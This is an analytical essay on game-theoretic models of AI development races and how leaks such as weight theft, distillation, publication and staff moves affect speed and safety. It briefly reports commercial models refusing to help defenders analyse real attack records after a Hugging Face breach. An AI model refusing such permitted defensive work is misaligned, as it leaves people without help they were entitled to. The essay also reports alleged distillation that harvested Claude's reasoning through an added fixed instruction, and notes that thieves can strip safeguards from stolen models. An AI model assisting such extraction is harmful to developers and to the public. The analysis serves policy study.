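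Spending also has to fall a long way before it delays arrival much. In Gan's formula for arrival, a 40% cut in research, which both leaks caused in the simple contest, delays the end of the takeoff from 18 months to 21. Computing power keeps growing, so a slower lab does its later research with more of it.

A leak that reaches only some labs would slow the race less. When one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its research share to 10% and the others are free to choose, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 46%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. A lab whose secrets leak might cut back like this, but its rivals would also be using its findings. If leaked technology turned a two-lab race into a three-lab one, the takeoff would shorten from 27.7 months to 18. Gan notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

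How much of the race is due to the contest depends on the order in which Gan makes two changes. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, removing the contest closes only another 39%. The average is 65%. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%, so leakage that acts only on the contest would do less to slow the labs.

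All these numbers describe a scenario, and the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so that pace is an assumption of the model, not a prediction. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that share. The labs' safety effort is also fixed, so the model can't show whether a closer race would make them less careful.

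### Firms that choose when to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each advance at the same fixed speed until they stop for good. Leakage therefore can't change the firms' speed, but it can change how far they go. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where further gains in profit no longer justify the danger.

The paper has no spillover term, but one of its examples includes a parameter for how strongly a technological lead affects a firm's market share. With values from one of its figures, where this sensitivity is 1, the ceiling is about 3.5 units of development, and firms face a 78% chance of disaster on the way to it. If leakage closed half of any lead before customers noticed it, the sensitivity would be 0.5, the ceiling about 2.5 units and the chance of disaster 58%. This assumes that firms expect the leakage to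 continue.

A single theft has the opposite effect in the same example. Suppose a rival has dropped out at the start. The leader continues alone to about 1.9 units, with a 44% chance of disaster. By then it has 87% of the market and little to gain from a bigger lead. If the rival instead holds stolen technology worth 1 unit, the leader has more customers to win back, so it continues to about 2.3 units and the chance of disaster rises to 54%. This is because a continuing leak reduces the value of any future lead, whereas a single theft reduces only the current one.

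The transparency parameter in *Racing to Ruin* measures how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped, which is separate from copying. If firms learn this too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Shortening the delay, for example with a spy, doesn't always help. If the firms are also unsure whether their rival is rational, faster news can make each prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which can remove the equilibrium in which both stop early.

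Firms in the second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's profit grows at a rate a with its own capability and shrinks at a rate b with its rival's. Safety research advances at speed g, and full-speed development at speed 1. A single number, the effective hazard, measures the danger of racing. Pacing, in which both firms keep level with safety research, can be stable when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(a − b). A permanent race is stable when it is at most (1 − g)a.

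In one of their examples, a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so both racing and pacing are possible. Suppose a quarter of any lead continually leaks to the follower (λ = 0.25). Each step the leader takes then also improves the rival's product, so the growth rate of the leader's profit falls from 2 to 1.75. This lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.875, which is below the hazard, so a permanent race is no longer stable. A leader gains by slowing down for a while, because slowing avoids some danger and the part of its lead that it gives up is now worth less.

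The lower limit stays at 0.5 because leakage has no gap to close when the two firms are level. This calculation covers only the leader's side. A complete solution would also have to include the follower, which has less reason to do its own research when it receives free progress.

Leakage also makes it less profitable to cheat on a mutual slowdown. The lead that a firm builds in secret during the deployment lag normally lasts even after the rival responds, but leakage removes part of it. Firms could therefore sustain the slowdown even with a somewhat longer lag.

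### When speed takes resources from safety

The labs in Gan's model and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can go faster without taking money from safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed industry total of resources, a larger part goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

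In this model, leakage would make being first less valuable by giving losers part of the prize. It would also let new firms compete, which would split the industry further and push it towards speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring arrival sooner, so leakage should too if stolen technology works like extra resources. Whether extra resources raise or lower risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The Harris summary suggests that they are most likely to help safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then spend more on both safety and speed.

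In a small contest with fixed budgets, separate from the published model, leakage moves resources from speed to safety. Two firms each have a budget of 1 and put x into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total speed, and the winner's AI is safe with probability 1 − x. With no leakage and no prize for the loser, each firm puts a third of its budget into speed, so the chance of a safe outcome is 67%. If a quarter of each firm's speed also counts for its rival, each puts 23% into speed and the chance of a safe outcome rises to 77%. If the loser gets a fifth of the prize, without leakage, the chance is 73%.

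In this contest, a leak during the race improves safety because the firms start level and the leak takes away part of any advantage they try to gain. In the 2013 model, a leak reduces safety because it removes the leader's existing lead. A developer that begins with a large lead and expects further leaks would face both effects.

Leaks may also make rivals' systems more alike. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper on when firms deploy AI, find that more closely correlated technologies make a race to the bottom more likely, in which first-mover advantages lead firms to deploy too early. They also find that firms may delay entering the market to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost. A leak of technology could therefore speed up deployment, while a leak of test results could delay it.

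## How do real leaks correspond to the parameters?

A leak raises capability leakage (λ) if it helps a rival before the race ends, and prize leakage (φ) if it helps the loser afterwards. The main channels for leaks differ in how soon they help a rival, how long the help lasts, and what else the rival needs to use what leaked.

| Channel | During the race | After the race | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
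| Stolen model weights | High λ at first, fading as the leader moves on | φ, if the copy is still worth running | Computing power |
| Stolen algorithms and training methods | λ that builds up slowly and lasts | Some φ, after the loser builds its own system | Computing power and engineering detail |
| Training on the leader's outputs | Steady λ | φ | What the leader has released |
| Publication or open release | λ for every rival at once | φ for every loser | What the publisher leaves out |
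| Staff who change employer | λ, while the leader also loses capability | Little φ | How much a few people know |

The assignments in the table are judgements, and the worked examples below are original calculations.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A rival that copies them and has enough chips can run the model at once, but it may not be able to build the next one. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short, informal blog post by Banerjee, argues that weights reveal a model's architecture and little else about how its developer made it. Stolen methods don't give the rival a system right away, but they speed up its research.

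Suppose a follower is six months behind and would otherwise keep pace with the leader. If it steals weights that it can run but not improve, it matches the leader immediately, but its capability then stays fixed while the leader moves on. After six months its own research has caught up with the stolen model and the theft no longer helps. Suppose instead that it steals methods that let it advance one and a half times as fast until it reaches the point where the leader stood at the time of the theft. That takes four months, after which the follower stays four months behind.

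| Time from theft to the end of the race | λ from weights | λ from methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 2 months | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 4 months | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0.33 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0.33 |

A thief that took both the weights and the methods would keep more of the gain, and Banerjee thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the methods too. Banerjee also describes a case in which stealing the weights alone would have a lasting effect. If a developer were using an unreleased model that made its research several times faster, a rival that stole the model could speed up its own research. The theft would stop the gap from growing, even if it didn't close it.

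A shortage of computing power limits what a rival can gain from either kind of theft. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A rival this short of chips could run a stolen model for some purposes but would struggle to train its successor or take the winner's customers. Banerjee expects that a state without large data centres couldn't match the original developer's prices, and that the developer could respond by releasing a better model. In the model's terms, the winner's value W would hardly fall, and the loser's value L would rise only by what the copy is worth for the loser's own use. A thief can also remove the stolen model's safeguards, which raises the chance that the copy causes a disaster.

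*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the size of the leak from stolen methods depends on how AI advances. If progress comes mainly from training larger models with known techniques, a stolen algorithm is worth little to a rival that can't afford the larger model. If progress depends on a few simple ideas, a single spy could pass them on. The essay also describes a middle category, the many engineering details needed to make a large training run work. Spies can pass these on too if they take enough material. They gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American bomb project.

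The International AI Safety Report 2026 identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public since, but SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) describes two attacks on METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In March 2026 attackers stole an access key and used about $600,000 worth of credit for public models. In May other attackers probed METR's systems to try to gain access to frontier models, and METR found no evidence that they reached any non-public data.

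The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has stolen model weights, because successful spies stay hidden for a long time. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall were the two most important spies in the atomic bomb project. British and American intelligence identified Fuchs only in 1949, and Hall's spying did not become public until 1995.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers do it legitimately with their own models, but a rival can also do it by sending large numbers of questions to the leader's product. During a race this resembles steady leakage, because the rival can repeat it with each new release.

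A rival can distil only what the leader lets people use. Suppose the leader's best model is private and two months ahead of its public one, and the follower is six months behind the private model. Distillation could then close at most four of the six months, so λ could not exceed 0.67.

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Moonshot more than 23 million over the same months, and to DeepSeek more than 12 million in two weeks of July. It alleges that Alibaba added to each request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its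 reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on the results.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used a different method, passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude and keeping the answers as training data (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of using Claude to build its training infrastructure and to help research model design. This use is closer to leaked methods than to distillation, because it speeds up the rival's research. A developer could get the same kind of help by paying for access like any other customer, so some leakage comes from selling a product that is good at AI research.

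OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The US government had already done so in July. Michael Kratsios, a Trump administration tech official, claimed that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

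Outside researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) were not convinced by the July claim. They pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. The accusers have a commercial or political interest in the charge, and nobody outside the companies has been able to check the account records.

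Even if the counts of exchanges are accurate, they measure how much data a rival collected, not how many months of work the data saved, so they can't be used as values of λ. One test suggests that distillation may copy some abilities better than others. When British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it beat every other open-weight model but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for the gap.

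### Publication, open release and staff moves

A publication reaches every rival at once, and its author chooses what to leave out. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. The report left out important details, but Soviet engineers used it as a general guide to separating isotopes and a checklist of problems to solve. Spies then filled some of the gaps. The two leaks were worth more together than separately, so adding an estimate for each channel could understate the total.

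Releasing a model's weights openly has much the same effect as letting every rival steal them, except that everyone knows about it. Nobody can withdraw an open model, and users can remove its safeguards. Most of today's strongest open-weight models come from developers that trail the leader. Their releases make the teams ranked below them more capable, and may turn some of those teams into competitors, but don't directly leak the leader's capability.

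*Nuclear Espionage* emphasises tacit knowledge, which people can't easily write down, such as a researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Spies can't easily copy it, but employees take it with them when they change jobs. The Soviet Union brought home some of its agents, but its distrust of them limited their usefulness. AI companies hire from one another openly and don't have this difficulty. States can also accidentally drive experts to a rival. The United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

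The definition of λ assumes that the leader keeps all its capability, which is false when researchers leave for a rival. In the running example, the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If a group of researchers moves from the leader to the follower, and this lowers the leader's capability by 0.05 and raises the follower's by 0.05, the gap falls to 0.1 and the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The follower has gained only a quarter of the original gap, but safety falls as much as it would with λ = 0.5.

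### What the Soviet bomb suggests about λ

The Soviet bomb offers a rare estimate of what a rival would have done without the leak. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, and the design was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway, whom *Nuclear Espionage* quotes, thought the Soviets could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying. The lag would then have been six or seven years instead of four. Spying closed two of six years or three of seven, which gives

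λ = 2/6 ≈ 0.33 or λ = 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

This measures the gap in time rather than in capability, and the counterfactual date is one historian's judgement. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the Soviets saved any time, because they checked and adapted the stolen data so laboriously. On that view λ could be close to zero. He concedes, however, that they "surely saved much uncertainty".

A leak can shorten the expected lag just by reducing uncertainty. Suppose that, without spying, the Soviets were equally likely to finish in 1949 or 1952. Their average lag would have been 5.5 years, so a leak that ruled out the later date would have cut it by 1.5 years, or about 0.27 of the total. *Nuclear Espionage* sides with Holloway, because checking a design is easier than inventing one, but calls his estimate a subjective guess. This case supports only a range, from near zero to 0.43.

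The estimate also combines the two parameters. If the race was to build the first bomb, the United States won it in 1945, and everything that brought the Soviet bomb forward after that date was prize leakage. It counts as capability leakage only if the race was for something later, such as the stronger arsenal in the 1950s.

The stolen plutonium design was valuable partly because the Western Allies had bought up most of the high-quality uranium ore. The Soviets would have found it slow and expensive to make a uranium bomb from what was left, and the plutonium design let them use poorer ore. They could use the design because, as Holloway stresses, their own physicists were already very good. A less capable country might have gained much less from the same 10,000 pages. Neither condition carries over exactly to AI, though a rival short of chips might use stolen methods to get more out of the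 chips it has.

### How far behind are the followers now?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured each day's lag from the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open one. The average rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. The equivalent figure for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

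The true lag may be longer, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily for public tests and leading companies don't always release their best systems. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though faulty hosting of the open models by outside providers may exaggerate the private figure.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (Z.ai), matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks, and one almost seven months older on simulated attacks against whole networks. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, because it used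 fewer of those tests, and warns against applying any of its cyber results to other abilities. It also thinks its set-up slightly underrates open models.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks when it came out, but rated it well below the strongest closed US models. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber. Epoch used different tests from AISI, so its higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

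In the 2013 model, the follower is the second most capable team, so none of these figures is the gap between leader and follower. In the scores that Epoch published with its May estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 151.6. Google was less than 3 points behind OpenAI and Moonshot almost 8, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. If enmity is equal between all teams, Google's position limits OpenAI's safety level, and a leak to Moonshot changes nothing until Moonshot passes Google. Moonshot would set the limit only if the enmity between OpenAI and Moonshot were about 2.9 times that between OpenAI and Google.

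### Why a lag does not reveal λ

A lag of four months could mean that the follower's own research is nearly as fast as the leader's, or that the follower depends heavily on leaks. Suppose the follower's own research moves at a fraction g of the leader's speed, and it also absorbs a share ρ of the remaining gap each month. The lag stops changing when the follower's total progress matches the leader's speed, which happens when the lag is (1 − g)/ρ months. The table shows three combinations that give a steady lag of four months. The first uses the illustrative monthly rate from *Agreements Have a Clock*.

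| Follower's own speed (leader = 1) | Share of the gap absorbed per month | Lag now | Lag after a year without leaks | λ over that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 10.6% | 4 months | 9.1 months | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 4 months | 6.4 months | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0% | 4 months | 4 months | 0 |

The last column compares the lag with leaks to the lag without them, and its values range from zero to more than a half. The calculation assumes that the follower wouldn't work harder if the leaks stopped. If it did work harder, stopping the leaks would set it back less, so λ would be lower than the values in the first two rows.

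The two sources are hard to separate even for a single model, as Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model on chosen examples. Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Zhipu in June and July, shortly before the release, and alleges that Zhipu collected Claude's reasoning for use in its GLM models. Both claims could be true, because answers distilled from Claude can be used as post-training data. Even an outsider who knew exactly how much the model had improved couldn't tell how much of the gain came from Zhipu's own work.

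A sudden stop in a leak would be better evidence of its size than any single lag. Anthropic has reported early signs that new safeguards cut the data rivals could harvest by 90% to 99%. If the rivals' progress then slowed relative to similar developers that had never distilled Claude, the difference would give a rough estimate of the leak. But the rivals may have found another source. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays anonymous sources' claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's models instead, though no public technical evidence confirms this. If they did, their progress might continue unchanged, and an observer could wrongly conclude that distillation had never mattered.

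## Does better security make a race safer?

In the 2013 model, security makes a race safer if it stops rivals from copying the leader's progress before the race ends. If it only stops them from copying the finished AI afterwards, it makes the race more dangerous, because losing becomes worse. Most real security prevents some copying of both kinds.

### The case for stopping spies

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues for better security. It cites the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which risk is greatest when rivals are hostile, when they know about one another's projects and, given that knowledge, when the leader is only slightly ahead. Spying should narrow the lead, spread knowledge of rival projects and increase hostility, so people who worry about AI safety have a reason to oppose it even if they don't care which project wins.

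A few spies can be enough to leak a project's secrets to a rival. Fewer than 0.1% of the people who worked on the American atomic bomb project spied for the Soviet Union. The exposure in 1946 of Alan Nunn May, who had passed on material from the Canadian reactor project, may also have made states less willing to put nuclear weapons under international control.

Theft can also make the thief bolder. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared that the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought the new Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. The essay infers that without the spying, the Korean War might have come later or not at all. The 2013 model leaves out this effect, because copying in that model only makes the loser less desperate to win.

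The essay's point about knowledge is its weakest, because public information is sometimes safer than private information in the 2013 model. Its author also accepts an exception from Stafford and colleagues, in whose model a hostile follower may gamble when it is far behind and stop once it catches up. The author thinks the extra enmity from spying outweighs this, but doesn't estimate either effect. The argument also leaves out the value of a stolen copy to the loser after the race.

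Secrecy is the obvious defence against spies, but it has drawbacks. If developers already struggle to tell what goals their systems have, secrecy leaves fewer people able to notice a problem. Background checks may drive researchers away from careful developers and towards rivals that don't check. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the essay, warns that controls on information rarely end quickly and may not stop a technology from spreading. In the early Cold War, secrecy may have helped the United States build a large thermonuclear arsenal without seriously studying the catastrophic risks of using it.

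A reader of the essay also objected that a lead gives a developer room for safety work only if the developer knows it is ahead. Under complete secrecy, a cautious leader would assume that a rival was level with it and do as little safety work as it could. The author replied that a project can keep its techniques secret while letting others see its achievements. The reader then asked how to make such disclosure honest and credible, and the exchange ends there.

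### The case that security encourages racing

The opposing argument is about the finished AI. If a rival can easily steal the winner's model weights, the winner's advantage won't last and the loser won't be without the AI for long. Secure weights make winning more valuable and losing worse, and both give states more reason to race. Security may have this side effect and still do more good than harm.

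The argument agrees with the formula for effective enmity, which rises when winning is worth more or losing is worth less. In the running example, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 if everyone expects a theft that moves a tenth of the prize to the loser, but 0.4 if security prevents the theft.

The result reverses if theft of the weights would hurt both sides, because preventing it then raises the leader's safety level. The argument also no longer applies if the winner could dominate its rival immediately, because protecting the weights couldn't make losing any worse.

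### Which kind of security supports which argument?

The table starts from a race in which half of the capability gap closes (λ = 0.5) and the loser expects to recover half its loss (φ = 0.5). Each kind of security cuts one leak to 0.1. The risks are original calculations for two teams with enmity of 1 and a capability range of 1, assuming the winner loses nothing when it is copied.

| What security protects | λ | φ | No information | Private | Public |
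|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Progress during the race | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10% | 60% | 45% |
| The finished AI | 0.5 | 0.1 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 68% | 67% |

Protecting progress makes the race safer in every column, as the essay concludes, but protecting only the finished AI makes it more dangerous, which supports the opposing argument. When security reduces both leaks equally, these effects cancel under no information or public information. Under private information the race still becomes safer, because compensating the loser has little effect on safety in that case.

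These figures count only the risk from the winner's AI. Suppose the loser's copy would also have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. In the running example, with both leaks at 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the total chance of disaster is 64%. If better security stops both leaks, the safety level stays at 0.4 but the loser has no copy, so the chance falls to 60%.

When security protects the leader's progress, the table gives a risk of 60% if each team knows only its own capability and 45% if all teams know each other's. In this setting, hiding techniques but revealing achievements is safer than hiding both.

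A developer can't easily separate protecting its progress during the race from protecting the finished model. The controls that stop a thief from copying a half-trained model also protect the finished one, and nobody can be sure in advance which model will decide the race. Protecting research notes, training code and engineering details comes closest to protecting progress alone, because stolen methods help a rival during the race but are much less useful to a loser that lacks the computing power to apply them.

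Timing also creates a commitment problem for the leader. During the race, the leader benefits if the follower expects to get a copy of the weights after losing. In the running example, with λ at 0.1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.72 when the follower expects to recover half its loss and 0.4 when it expects to recover a tenth. After winning, the leader no longer needs to reassure a rival, and if a copy would hurt it even slightly, it would rather keep the weights secure. A follower that foresees this won't expect a copy, so the leader needs to make a promise that it will still want to keep after it wins.

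### Sharing as a bargain

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a leader that shares technology on purpose. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons. The draft is marked preliminary.

In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money, sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery may produce transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss. During the race, the two states split the benefit of the knowledge they have in common, and the leader gets the whole benefit of what it alone knows.

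Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes or the follower starts research, the two compete without sharing from then on. The leader does not share the last discovery, the transformative AI.

Both states can gain from this. In the paper's main example, each side loses an average of 0.25 per period to accidents from each state that does research, so it loses 0.5 if both do research and 0.25 if only the leader does. The follower also saves its research budget of 1 per period and still receives new technology.

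Both will accept the bargain only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A follower close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader far ahead will probably win anyway, so it would rather keep its discoveries than share them. In the example, the bargain works only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. If the follower is one behind, it would break the deal, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

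When early discoveries bring little benefit, there is no upper limit on the gap at which a deal is possible. A follower that is far enough behind either gives up without a deal or accepts one, and the leader may be willing to share however large the gap is, to avoid the accidents that the follower's research would cause. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If early discoveries are extremely valuable, no deal is possible at any gap.

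Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing in the example from 4 to 1 per period, the follower would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to offer it. Prize leakage would also reduce this penalty, so expected theft after the race could remove the leader's reason to share. The 2013 model leaves out this effect because it has no agreements, and in it prize leakage only ever makes teams safer.

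### Why not pay the follower instead?

A single payment fails because the follower can take the money and continue its research. Regular payments can fail too. A follower that does no research and receives no technology falls further behind with each of the leader's discoveries. Suppose it would give up without being paid once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would then stop paying. At four behind, the follower knows that the next discovery will end the payments, so it would rather start racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and sees no point in paying the follower when it is three behind, and the same reasoning rules out a deal at two and at one.

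Sharing technology avoids this problem because the follower could always return to the race, so the leader keeps its promise. When discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off, sharing works and payment fails. If discoveries are rare, a follower may receive payments for so long that it has no reason to break the deal, and for some parameter values only payment works.

The bargain doesn't always need good monitoring. In one extension of the model, the follower can do research in secret. In another, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, and the leader promises one piece of technology every fixed number of periods. A missed delivery ends the deal. The bargain survives for some parameter values in both cases, but it is more fragile when discoveries are hidden, because the follower can't tell an unlucky leader with nothing to hand over from one that is cheating.

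Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of weapons technology to new states. Other countries objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. Several of them could build a bomb within a decade, according to a 1958 American intelligence estimate. The final text of 1968 promised the objectors access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, since these countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but not so close that they refused to sign.

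The case is open to dispute. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that gave up the bomb, and that it also shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes this less likely. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have them, but alliances and American security guarantees also help explain why the number is so low.

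### How agreed sharing differs from theft

Under a sharing agreement, the leader chooses what to give. In Stafford and Trager's model, it hands over older technology that it has already tested, so the follower avoids the accidents that came with discovering it. A thief takes whatever it can reach, which may be the newest and least tested system, and doesn't get the people who know how to run it safely. The leader also stops sharing if the follower breaks its promise, whereas a thief can keep racing with what it took.

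Better security makes a sharing agreement more valuable, because a follower that can steal the technology has little reason to give up research to get it. Stafford and Trager likewise argue that limiting the spread of dangerous technology keeps it useful as a reward.

Too much security can also prevent a deal. In their example, a leak that brings the follower from three discoveries behind to two makes a deal possible, but one that brings it from two to one makes a deal impossible. A leader that blocks every leak before negotiating may end up with a lead so large that it no longer wants to share. The model doesn't include the choice of safety level, so it shows how sharing could end a race but not how much care the leader would take on its own.

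### Who does withholding delay?

Developers also choose how much leaks when they decide whether to publish a model's weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies for a finished model with dangerous uses: offering it only through the developer's own service, giving selected defenders a copy before general release, releasing it openly with safeguards, and releasing it openly with almost none.

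Withholding a model delays only those who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Skilled adversaries may steal the weights, train on the model's answers or use a foreign model. Small defenders, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software, often can't get an equivalent. In Commey's baseline, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 1.43. After a year of withholding, an open release would give new access to the 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders who hadn't yet found one.

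This doesn't settle whether to release such a model. Casual attackers have almost no other way to get one, so release gives them nearly the model's full benefit, and nobody can recall the copies. At Commey's baseline values, early access for defenders is best, with safeguarded open release close behind. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, safeguarded release is best in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. All the values are illustrative, and these shares aren't probabilities. They also depend on the ranges Commey tests, with permanent control best in 7.7% of cases when the ranges are narrower and 32.3% when they are wider.

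A head start helps defenders only if they finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute. At the baseline speeds, the best window of 1.72 years gives them about a 72% chance of doing so. If defenders needed two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window would give defenders only an 11% chance, and no window would raise it above one in nine.

In Commey's model, adversaries can acquire a substitute through different routes, and the rates for those routes add up. The baseline rates are 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If theft accounts for 0.3 of the adversaries' 0.95, security that stopped all theft would lower their rate to 0.65, and they would wait about 1.54 years, slightly longer than the defenders. Withholding a model makes more sense for a developer that can prevent its theft, and secure storage slows thieves without further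 delaying honest users.

Restrictions have already hampered one defender. In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with commercial models. The models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the work by running the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey cautions that one can't tell from this one incident how often such refusals happen.

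Commey's model begins after development has finished, so it can't show whether a policy of secrecy or openness would change how fast developers race. It does add a reason to ask who receives a leak in the race models, because the parameters λ and φ describe only rivals, and most of the defenders and casual attackers in Commey's model are outside the race.

### Would a leader spend a secured lead on safety?

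Much of the practical case for security rests on the idea that a lead gives developers time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. He says coordination could provide this time without the United States giving up its lead.

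That lead also limits the slowdown. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei accepts this for any slowdown that only democratic countries join. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants restrictions on chip exports to China, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. In 2025 he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed".

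The 2013 model's assumptions nearly guarantee a result that supports him. In the model, a leader gains nothing from winning by more, so it uses its whole lead for safety, until it is fully safe. Real developers can also use a lead to gain profit, military advantage or a still larger lead. Kumari reports that US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

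Fudenberg and Koh allow for this choice in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their firms care about profit, and if the danger is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium. Pacing becomes easier to sustain when the danger is greater, when safety research moves faster or when firms are more patient. But a permanent race can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as development. When a leader pauses, the AI it has already built stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

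Suppose the leader is one year ahead of its rival and one year of full-speed development beyond what safety research can handle. If the leader pauses and safety research moves half as fast as development, the research needs two years to catch up. The rival draws level after one year, when the research is only halfway there. The leader therefore needs a two-year lead for safety research to catch up before the rival does, and any leak during the pause means it needs a longer one.

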